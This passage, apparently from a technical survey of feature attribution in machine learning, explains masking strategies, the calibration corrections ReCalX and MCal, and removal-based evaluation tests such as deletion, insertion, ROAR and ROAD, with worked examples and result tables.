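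Layer masking requires full access to the network, because it replaces every layer with a version that handles masks. Vision transformers also remained more robust than a ResNet-50 with layer masking. When a ResNet-50 was trained on images with grey patches, plain grey worked best for some classes, such as crates and pizzas, as long as part of the object was visible. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore recommend choosing the masking method to suit the model and the image.

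### Language models trained on masked text

A language model can learn what a mask token means if its training text contains many of them. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026, learned in this way. Its developers divide each training passage into blocks and draw a random noise level between 0 and 1 for each block. At a level of 0.3, each token in the block has a 30% chance of becoming a mask token. The model then learns to restore the missing tokens:

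$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the passage with its masks and $M$ is the set of masked positions. Since every block has its own noise level, the model often has to complete one block when an earlier one has many masks. This resembles debugging a model by hiding words in a prompt and scoring the response.

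Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of removing a feature. The second, validity, is that the model was trained on inputs with features removed in the same way. Training on masked text is meant to ensure validity.

The model learns to treat the mask token more like "unknown word" than "no word", because its task is to predict the missing word. This is useful in a sentence like "The payment did not arrive", where masking "not" leaves the claim open instead of reversing it. But masking a word therefore changes little if the rest of the text makes the word easy to guess. This makes the results close to conditional values, with the same drawback of dividing credit among words that carry the same information.

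Steerling-8B computes its input attributions with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the reference. Training covers the two ends of the path from the mask token to the real word, but not the points in between, which are numerical blends of the two. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole path as familiar to the model. Replacing one word at a time with a mask token and recording the change in the output would avoid the blends.

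There is still little evidence that this training improves input attribution. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report all concern the human-readable concepts inside the model, not its input attributions. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't isolate any loss in performance from training on masks, because the model also has a special layer for concepts. The approach only helps someone who can choose which model to deploy, not someone debugging a next-token model already in use, although fine-tuning on masked text, as in counterfactual training, is a variant that takes less compute.

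### Stand-in models

Another option is to leave the original model unchanged and train a second one that accepts masked inputs. EVAL-X and FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, both do this, but they train the second model on different targets.

EVAL-X trains its stand-in on randomly masked inputs with the correct labels, so the stand-in learns how likely each class is given only the visible features. FastSHAP usually trains its stand-in to take a masked input and reproduce the original model's output for the complete input. It then uses the stand-in to train another network that returns all of an input's Shapley values in a single run. Frye and colleagues' supervised estimator of conditional values works the same way as FastSHAP's stand-in.

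The stand-in may not share the original model's faults. Balasubramanian and Feizi say of retraining in general that the new model is "only a surrogate" and so may not be very useful for interpreting the old one. How serious this is depends on what the stand-in is trained to predict. If a classifier labels every husky in snow as a wolf, a stand-in trained on correct labels will learn to call these dogs huskies, so its attributions will describe a model without the fault, whereas one trained on the classifier's outputs will repeat the mistake.

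Copying the outputs still doesn't reproduce how the original computes them. A stand-in trained to copy any of the four alarm models will learn that a reading of 1 from one sensor is enough to predict the alarm, even if the original ignores that sensor.

Anyone using a stand-in should at least check that it agrees with the original on complete inputs, including those the original gets wrong. If they disagree, the attributions don't describe the original. Even if they agree, the attributions show which features predict the original's output, and these may not be the ones it uses.

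### How poor calibration distorts importance scores

A debugger can keep using the original model and correct its outputs. The debugger runs the model on masked inputs as usual, then adjusts the results before computing any attribution. ReCalX, by Decker and colleagues, adjusts the model's confidence.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 photographs an 80% probability of "dog", about 80 of them should show dogs. A model can be calibrated on complete photographs but badly overconfident on masked ones.

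Decker and colleagues worked out what this does to a measure of importance that covers a whole data set. The predictive power of a set of features $S$ is how much the model's average loss falls when $S$ is visible instead of nothing:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[-\log f_\varnothing(X)_Y] - \mathbb{E}[-\log f_S(X)_Y]$$

Here $f_S(X)_Y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $Y$ when only $S$ is visible, and $f_\varnothing$ is its output when everything is masked. They prove that this quantity has three parts:

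$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S; Y)}_{\text{mutual information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The baseline bias is the distance between the true class frequencies $P_Y$ and the model's output for a fully masked input. The mutual information is how much the model's output reveals about the correct class, which is what an importance score should measure. The calibration error is the average KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the model's output, where the frequencies are taken over the inputs that receive that output.

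The proof is short when the fully masked output is the same for every input, as it is with a fixed fill but not with blurring. The loss with $S$ visible is the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the output, $H(Y \mid f_S)$, plus the calibration error. The loss with nothing visible is the original uncertainty, $H(Y)$, plus the baseline bias. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives the formula, because $H(Y) - H(Y \mid f_S)$ is the mutual information.

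Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, but a fully masked photograph gets 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat". The baseline bias is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

The unit is the nat, which is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones. This 0.51 is added to the score of every set of features, whether or not the set is informative. The following invented cases show the effect:

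| What is visible | Model's output | Baseline bias | Mutual information | Calibration error | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 90% dog | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 0 |
| A patch of sky | Always 50% dog | 0.511 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
| A paw | 99% for one class, right 75% of the time | 0.511 | 0.131 | 0.597 | 0.045 |
| The face | 100% for one class, always right | 0.511 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.204 |

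With nothing visible, the bias and the calibration error cancel. The sky carries no information about the animal, but it scores 0.511 because showing it moves the output away from a badly wrong default. The paw is informative, but the model's overconfidence reduces its score to 0.045. If the model were calibrated at every level of masking, the bias and the calibration error would both be zero, and the scores would equal the mutual information: 0 for the sky, 0.131 for the paw and 0.693 for the face.

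Decker and colleagues also give a bound for explanations of single predictions. Let $\phi$ be the attribution, $\phi^*$ the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give, and $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$ the largest calibration error over all sets of visible features. With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi(x) - \phi^*(x) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

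This bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. For 95% certainty, its second term alone is about 4.9, but the left-hand side can never exceed 4 because Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1. The formula for whole data sets supports calibrating on masked inputs much more strongly.

### A temperature for each level of masking

The standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

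$$f(x; T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 2, they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, but the order of the classes stays the same at any temperature.

Developers usually choose one temperature from complete inputs. ReCalX chooses a separate one for each level of masking, in a procedure that Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, set out as follows:

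1. Divide the share of hidden features into ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. Take 200 labelled examples that the model was not trained on. For each range, make ten randomly masked copies of every example, which gives 2,000 copies per range.
3. Run the model on the copies and find the temperature that makes its average loss on the correct labels as small as possible.
4. When computing an attribution, look up the temperature for the share of features hidden in each masked copy, and apply it to that copy's logits.

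Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on four image classifiers and on networks for tabular data, using at least 5,000 new examples from each data set. These are the largest calibration errors over all levels of masking, in nats:

| Model and data | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs with zeros as fill | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, same | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
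| Vision transformer, same | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, same | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Simple network, Credit table with averages as fill | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Simple network, Electricity table, same | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Tabular ResNet, Credit table, same | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

A single temperature chosen on complete inputs made the error larger for the vision transformer and for all three tabular examples. ReCalX reduced the error in every case, usually by more than 80%, though by only 7% for the tabular ResNet on the Credit data. Errors usually grew as more of the input was hidden, but ResNet-50's were largest when little was hidden, so one temperature for all masked inputs would not be enough either.

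Better calibration matters to a debugger only if the attributions improve. To test whether they do, Decker and colleagues ranked a table's columns by Shapley value, deleted the highest-ranked ones and trained a new model on the rest. If the ranking is good, the new model should do much worse. On the Electricity data, deleting the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. They report similar advantages on other tables when the two rankings differed.

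Because this test uses a new model, it shows that ReCalX's ranking is better at finding columns with information that the other columns can't replace, not that the original network relied on those columns more. The result fits the theorem, under which calibrated scores equal mutual information with the correct answer. Mutual information may be the wrong target for someone who suspects that a model depends on an uninformative column.

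ReCalX also brought explanations of photographs closer to what people consider important. For DenseNet121, the rank correlation between Shapley values and a record of the regions people found important rose from 0.164 to 0.240. The share of positive scores inside the box around the labelled object rose from 36.2% to 38.2%. These gains are encouraging but only indirect evidence of accuracy, since a network may use the background. In another test, explanations changed less after tiny changes to a photograph, which makes them more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

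With ReCalX, removing a feature can change the predicted probabilities even if the logits stay the same, because the removal may move the input into the next range of masking, which has a different temperature. This side effect can matter for small tables. Suppose a model ignores one of its 25 features and the logits for its two classes differ by 2. Hiding that feature when seven others are already hidden raises the hidden share from 28% to 32%. If the temperature rises from 1.5 to 2 at the 30% boundary, the probability falls from 0.79 to 0.73, and the explanation attributes the difference to the ignored feature. With fewer than ten features, almost every removal crosses a boundary. Occlusion is less vulnerable than Shapley values, which average over many levels of masking, because every copy with one feature hidden has the same temperature.

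### Correcting the predicted class

A temperature can't help when masking has changed the predicted class. If scattered black squares make ResNet-50 predict "crossword puzzle", that class stays on top at any temperature. MCal, by Sridhar and colleagues, allows the correction to change the order of the classes. It passes the model's list of logits $z$ through an affine map:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one row and one column per class, and $b$ has one offset per class. Each corrected logit is therefore a weighted sum of all the original logits plus the offset for its class.

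In an illustration by Sridhar and colleagues, a model gives a masked brain scan a 70% probability of "healthy" and 30% of "tumour", although the complete scan showed a tumour. Correction changes these to 40% "healthy" and 60% "tumour". The simplest map with this effect adds 1.25 to the tumour logit and leaves everything else unchanged.

In one example of the fault, a vision transformer correctly labelled a complete scan "tumour" and gave the same label when only some of the relevant areas were visible. But hiding irrelevant areas while leaving the tumour in view changed the label to "healthy". Across the data set, predictions for masked scans shifted towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

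To train the map, they run the model on each complete input $x$ and on a masked copy $x'$. They then choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for the copy predicts the class that the model gave to the complete input:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\Bigl[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\bigl(R(f(x')),\ \mathrm{Class}(f(x))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

MCal's target is the model's own prediction, not the correct label, so it needs no labelled data. It also preserves the model's mistakes on complete inputs, which someone debugging the model wants to keep. Like ReCalX, it works best with a separate correction for each level of masking.

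Sridhar and colleagues prove that this training problem is convex. This follows because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and the corrected logits are an affine function of $W$ and $b$. Ordinary training methods therefore approach the lowest loss that any affine map can reach on the training pairs, wherever they start, without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. In their experiments, training took five seconds or less.

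This guarantee covers only the training loss. It doesn't show that an affine map is flexible enough, that the map works on new inputs, or that the attributions become correct. It also doesn't directly cover missingness bias, which is computed from counts of predicted classes and so has no useful gradient.

The number of parameters can also be a problem. For $m$ classes, $W$ and $b$ together have $m^2 + m$ entries, which is 6 for two classes, 20 for four, and just over a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a map with more parameters than training examples may memorise the examples, and suggest penalising large weights or keeping only the diagonal of $W$.

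### The medical comparison

Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with six alternatives on eight medical data sets. They used a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, a set of decision trees, for patient records. The alternatives were:

- No correction, with the study's usual fills (column averages for tables).
- A different simple fill: average colours for images and deletion for words. For tables it was again the column average.
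- Retraining on inputs with each feature hidden half of the time.
- Built-in support for missing parts: an attention mask for the two transformers, and XGBoost's own code for missing values.
- Temperature scaling.
- Platt scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset.

The table shows the missingness bias by the KL measure (lower is better):

| Data set | No correction | Other fill | Retraining | Built-in support | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
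|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
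| PhysioNet records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| Heart-trace records | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight data sets. The exception was brain scans, where retraining had about a tenth of MCal's bias. Retraining also nearly matched MCal on the PhysioNet records, but it hardly helped with the exam questions.

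Built-in support for missing values sometimes increased the bias. The bias doubled on the breast cancer records, nearly tripled on the heart-trace records, and also rose on brain scans. A likely reason for the increase on the two tabular datasets is the way XGBoost treats missing values. At each split in a tree, it sends a missing value down one of two branches, and it learns which one from gaps in the training data. If the training data have few or no gaps, the choice is largely arbitrary, so the model can accept missing values without having learned to handle them.

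Small differences in this table mean little. On tabular data, "no correction" and "other fill" both use column averages, but their results differ by about 0.04 on two of the three data sets. A temperature can't change the predicted class, so the temperature column should match the uncorrected one. It nearly does on seven data sets, but on MedMCQA its value is 0.781 instead of 0.189. Something other than the temperature must have caused this. MCal's reductions are mostly much larger than 0.04, so these irregularities don't explain them.

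The comparison favours MCal in one respect, because MCal used a separate map for each level of masking, whereas retraining had to produce one model for all levels. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single MCal map typically does worse than retraining. When they trained both methods for longer on the tabular data, retraining beat MCal in some cases, though even a single map sometimes beat retraining.

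MCal's large lead over Platt scaling on the breast cancer records must come from how the researchers fitted the two corrections, not from the extra entries in $W$. These records have two classes, so only the difference between the two logits matters, and Platt scaling's multiplier and offset for each class can produce exactly the same probabilities as a full affine map. Standard calibration uses complete inputs, so MCal's main advantage in such cases is probably that it learns from masked ones.

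Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs rather than a deep fault in what the model has learned. Their results support this for the class frequencies they measured. They also tried MCal on a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, with a question about a drug's side effects. After correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes a location. This is a plausible improvement, but it is a single selected example. MCal also needs logits, which aren't available for many commercial models.

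### Choosing between ReCalX and MCal

The two corrections differ in what they can change and in what they treat as the right answer:

| | ReCalX | MCal |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at each masking level | One temperature | An affine map |
| Parameters per level for 2 classes | 1 | 6 |
| Parameters per level for 1,000 classes | 1 | 1,001,000 |
| Target for a masked input | The correct label | The model's prediction on the complete input |
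| Can change the predicted class | No | Yes |

ReCalX is the safer choice when there are many classes and few examples, and the model still ranks the classes sensibly. It can't correct a systematic shift towards one class. Suppose that 20% of scans show a tumour, but the model gives a fully masked scan a 90% probability of tumour. A temperature can lower this to 50% at best, which leaves a baseline bias of 0.19 nats. An offset in MCal can lower the probability to 20%. ReCalX also doesn't change which class the model predicts, so a deletion test that counts changed predictions gives the same result with and without it if the test removes the same features.

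Neither method can add information. If the logits for a masked input no longer depend on what is still visible, no function of them can restore that connection. Changing how the model calculates the logits can restore it. With the same weights and the same parts of the photographs visible, ResNet-50 classified far more photographs correctly with layer masking than with black squares. When accuracy on masked inputs is close to guessing, a different masking method or retraining is therefore more promising than an output correction.

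### Can MCal hide a real loss of evidence?

MCal trains the output for a masked input to match the prediction for the complete one. But if the mask covers the tumour, the prediction should change. A correction that always restored the original answer would make every feature look unimportant.

MCal doesn't go that far, because the map receives only the logits, not the scan, so it must give the same output for any two masked scans with the same logits. Cross-entropy is lowest when that output matches how often such scans were originally labelled "tumour". When everything is hidden, all scans have the same logits, so the best output is the overall share of tumour predictions. The corrected output therefore accurately reflects, on average, how much evidence is left.

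MCal can still be wrong about a particular scan. Suppose a model gives a complete scan a 95% probability of "tumour". Hiding the tumour lowers this to 30%, because evidence is lost. Hiding a piece of the skull also lowers it to 30%, but only as an artefact of the mask. If both masked copies have the same logits, MCal may raise both to 60%. The skull's importance score, which is the drop in probability, then falls from 0.65 to 0.35. That is an improvement, but the tumour's score wrongly falls by the same amount.

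Small tumours make this more likely. If a tumour fits into one of 16 regions and each training mask hides one region at random (the kind of mask occlusion uses), 15 out of 16 masked copies still show the tumour. The map then learns mostly from copies in which a switch to "healthy" was an artefact, so it will tend to reverse the switch even when the mask hides the tumour.

The evidence that MCal improves explanations is inconclusive. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP scored better on sufficiency with MCal, meaning that the selected features alone preserved more of the model's confidence. Removing the highest-ranked features also lowered confidence less, which Sridhar and colleagues count as greater robustness. But MCal is trained to keep the original prediction on masked inputs, so both measures would tend to improve even if the rankings stayed the same. The smaller drop in confidence could also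 mean that MCal hides evidence that those features matter, since removing truly important features should lower confidence.

A more direct test would use scans on which doctors have marked the tumour. Researchers could cover the tumour in one copy of each scan and an equal area of healthy tissue in another, then compare the corrected outputs. If MCal removes only artefacts, covering the tumour should still lower the output sharply, while covering healthy tissue should change it little.

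## Can tests that remove features tell a good attribution from a bad one?

Tests that remove features can catch some bad attributions, but a good score does not prove that an attribution is right. The score also depends on the fill, on the shape of the mask and, if the test trains a new model, on what that model learns.

These tests are also partly circular. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP measure importance by masking parts of an input, and researchers often check the results by masking the input again. If a model reacts to the mask itself, such as a black square, the attribution and the test contain the same error. This may be why LIME's scores for ResNet-50 did no better than random ones in Jain and colleagues' deletion test.

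### Deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed an early test of this kind for heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over a picture. A heatmap that covers a whole handwritten 3 doesn't show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8, even though it may look reasonable. Their test alters regions of the picture in the order the heatmap ranks them and records how the classifier's output changes.

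There are two possible orders. Removing the most relevant features first should make the output fall quickly, while removing the least relevant first should leave it nearly unchanged for as long as possible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores based on this idea, called deletion and insertion. Let $T_i$ be the $i$ highest-ranked of $d$ features, and let $f(x_S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are visible. The scores are then averages over all steps:

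$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x_{N \setminus T_i}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x_{T_i})$$

An attribution does well on these tests if its deletion score is low and its insertion score is high. Insertion starts from the fill alone and restores the most relevant features first. If the fill is the same, this produces the same images as removing the least relevant features first, in reverse order.

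In the example of the dog and its owner, Shapley values rank the head first, then the body, then the owner. Deleting them in that order gives outputs of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, for a score of 0.23. Inserting them in that order gives 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, for a score of 0.80. The opposite ranking does worse on both tests, scoring 0.53 for deletion and 0.50 for insertion.

All of these outputs come from the same table that produced the Shapley values. If the fill distorted an entry in that table, both the attribution and its grade would be wrong.

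RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the tests, has the same problem. It scores each pixel by averaging the model's output over random masks that leave it visible, with hidden pixels dimmed to zero. The deletion test then sets pixels to a constant value.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that, for language models, Value Zeroing, a method that zeroes features and records the effect, should in theory be the upper bound on both tests if they measure the change in probability. Strictly, this holds only for the first feature deleted, since later steps remove features in combination. Even so, a method can do well simply because it makes the same measurement as the test.

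Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce attributions with high insertion scores. At each training step, their method keeps a random number of top-ranked features and adjusts the ranking so that the model's output stays close to the original. A high insertion score then shows mainly that the training worked, so the paper also reports other measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that optimising the insertion curve can produce high confidence from entirely black inputs.

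Both tests remain in common use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies them to models that combine images and text, and *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) calls them the standard protocol. The forecasting study also masks features in random order as a control. Across 30 sales series, masking in attribution order made forecasts worse much faster, which shows that the attributions predicted the model's response to the fill used for masking better than chance.

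### The fill can decide the winner

Petsiuk and colleagues knew that a fill can add evidence of its own. They note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

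The choice of fill affects which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 fills. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another, and it was also unstable for a vision transformer.

They show that this happens even with a linear model, which can't behave erratically on strange inputs. Suppose the output is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 5). Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second, so the best ranking puts the second feature first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by 1.5 on average for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The test with zeros favors methods that take account of the feature's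 value, such as occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients, while the test with noise favors methods that measure only the model's sensitivity, such as plain gradients. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two tests measure different things.

Insertion rankings changed much less when the fill changed, but Picard and colleagues don't think this makes them reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data by their measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures close to it. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of fill, so it favours methods that restore a recognisable picture quickly.

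A good fill for these tests should remove information and keep the picture close to the training data. None of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tried did both. In-painting can fail when a classifier recognises a husky by the snow, because the in-painter replaces the snow with more snow. Their own fill, an image optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero, gave a better compromise, but a separate one has to be made for each network.

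### ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the fill harmless by training a new model on it. (This Hooker is a different researcher from the one who studied shuffled columns.) Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test picture.
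2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.
5. Repeat for other shares, from 10% to 90%, and average over five training runs each time.

An experiment with random pixels shows why Hooker and colleagues wanted to retrain. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new ResNet-50 trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on pictures with replaced pixels.

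They then tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) all did worse than removing random pixels, and no better than a filter that marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of a picture, did not help.

Only two methods clearly beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the 15 attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring a single attribution, without any noisy copies, did only slightly better than random removal.

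### Why the retrained model matters

ROAR measures what a new model can learn without the removed pixels, which may not show what the original model relied on. In the alarm system, a correct attribution for the model "A alone" gives all the credit to A. But a new model trained without A is just as accurate because it can use B, so ROAR gives the correct attribution the worst possible score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model and that its accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information has been removed. They argue that a sudden drop at a higher level of removal would reveal such copies. They also argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. But a classifier that recognises wolves by snow may ignore the animal's face, and a new model trained without the face could still lose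 accuracy.

An artificial example shows the difference between the information the data contains and the information a model uses. Each case has 16 features, but only four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of the ordinary test. With ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone.

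However, the original model used those 12 features. They contain noise that also affects the informative ones, and a linear model can subtract it. In a simpler case, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the best prediction is the first minus the second. Removing the second feature makes that model's predictions worse, even though the feature can't be used to predict the label by itself. For someone debugging the original model, the test without retraining gave the more relevant result.

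### ROAD

Retraining also introduces a shortcut, because the new model can learn to predict the class from the positions of the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues' experiment with masks alone showed that those positions can carry almost as much information as the pictures.

Rong and colleagues use information theory to separate this effect from the one that the test should measure. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, $x'$ the picture after removal and filling, and $I$ the mutual information between two quantities. A retrained model's accuracy depends largely on $I(x'; C)$, which they split into three parts:

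$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(x'; C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The feature information is what someone who already knows the mask can learn about the class from the filled picture. The mask information is what someone can learn about the class from the mask alone. The mitigator is what someone who has seen the filled picture could still learn about the class from the mask. It is large when the fill hides the mask well and zero when the mask is plainly visible.

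For example, suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and both sides are equally common. A perfect attribution marks the object, so the test removes it completely. The remaining pixels are plain background, so the feature information is 0 bits. But the mask is always on the object's side, so its position provides 1 bit of information, which is enough to determine the answer.

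If the fill is a grey patch, the mask's position is visible. The mitigator is 0, the total is 1 bit, and a new model can reach 100% accuracy by finding the grey patch. ROAR would therefore give a perfect attribution the worst score. If the fill matches the background exactly, the picture no longer shows where the mask was. The mitigator is then 1 bit and cancels the mask information, so the new model can only guess.

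Rong and colleagues' test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), uses noisy linear imputation to hide the mask. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 60/12 = 100. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves for them together. It then adds a little random noise, which makes the averaging harder for a model to detect.

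On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in both removal orders and compared the rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

| Comparison | Average colour as fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
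| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows show why ROAD leaves out retraining. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware, about 99% less time. Skipping retraining also helps with debugging, because ROAD runs the original model.

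The better agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the rankings are correct. Two tests can agree because they share a bias. The two removal orders may also legitimately measure different strengths, since a method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at ordering the important ones.

### Blurring an attribution can improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Their argument starts from a mathematical result called the data processing inequality: processing a signal, without access to its source, cannot add information about that source. Let $A$ be an attribution map, $\tilde{A}$ a blurred copy, $X$ the picture, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. Then

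$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Blurring an attribution map uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. If the blurred map scores higher, that isn't evidence that it contains more information about the model.

They prove that a score can improve even when processing destroys all of this information. Suppose an input has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label always equals the first. The attribution is (2, 1) or (1, 2) depending on the model, equally often. ROAR removes the higher-ranked feature, so the first feature remains half the time, and the best new model is right in 75% of cases.

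If we replace both scores with their sum and subtract 0.1 from the second, both (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (3, 2.9). These new scores are the same for every model, so they contain no information about any of them. But ROAR now always removes the first feature, and the best new model is right only 50% of the time. This drop in accuracy gives the new scores a better ROAR rating than the original ones.

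This processing was designed to favour the informative feature, so the proof shows only that the problem is possible. To see whether it happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps for pictures of common objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and birds (CUB-200). For each test, they compared nine kinds of map on each data set at three levels of removal, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Many of the improvements were small, and the comparisons share data sets and methods, so the 81 results are not independent.

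Random masks show where the bias may come from. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the bird pictures, then retrained. Neither mask depends on a model:

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
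| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a new model can learn to work around scattered gaps but not to reconstruct a whole missing region. Balasubramanian and Feizi found the opposite pattern in a ResNet-50 without retraining, where scattered black squares reduced accuracy more than one large patch did. In both cases, the shape of the mask affects accuracy separately from what it hides.

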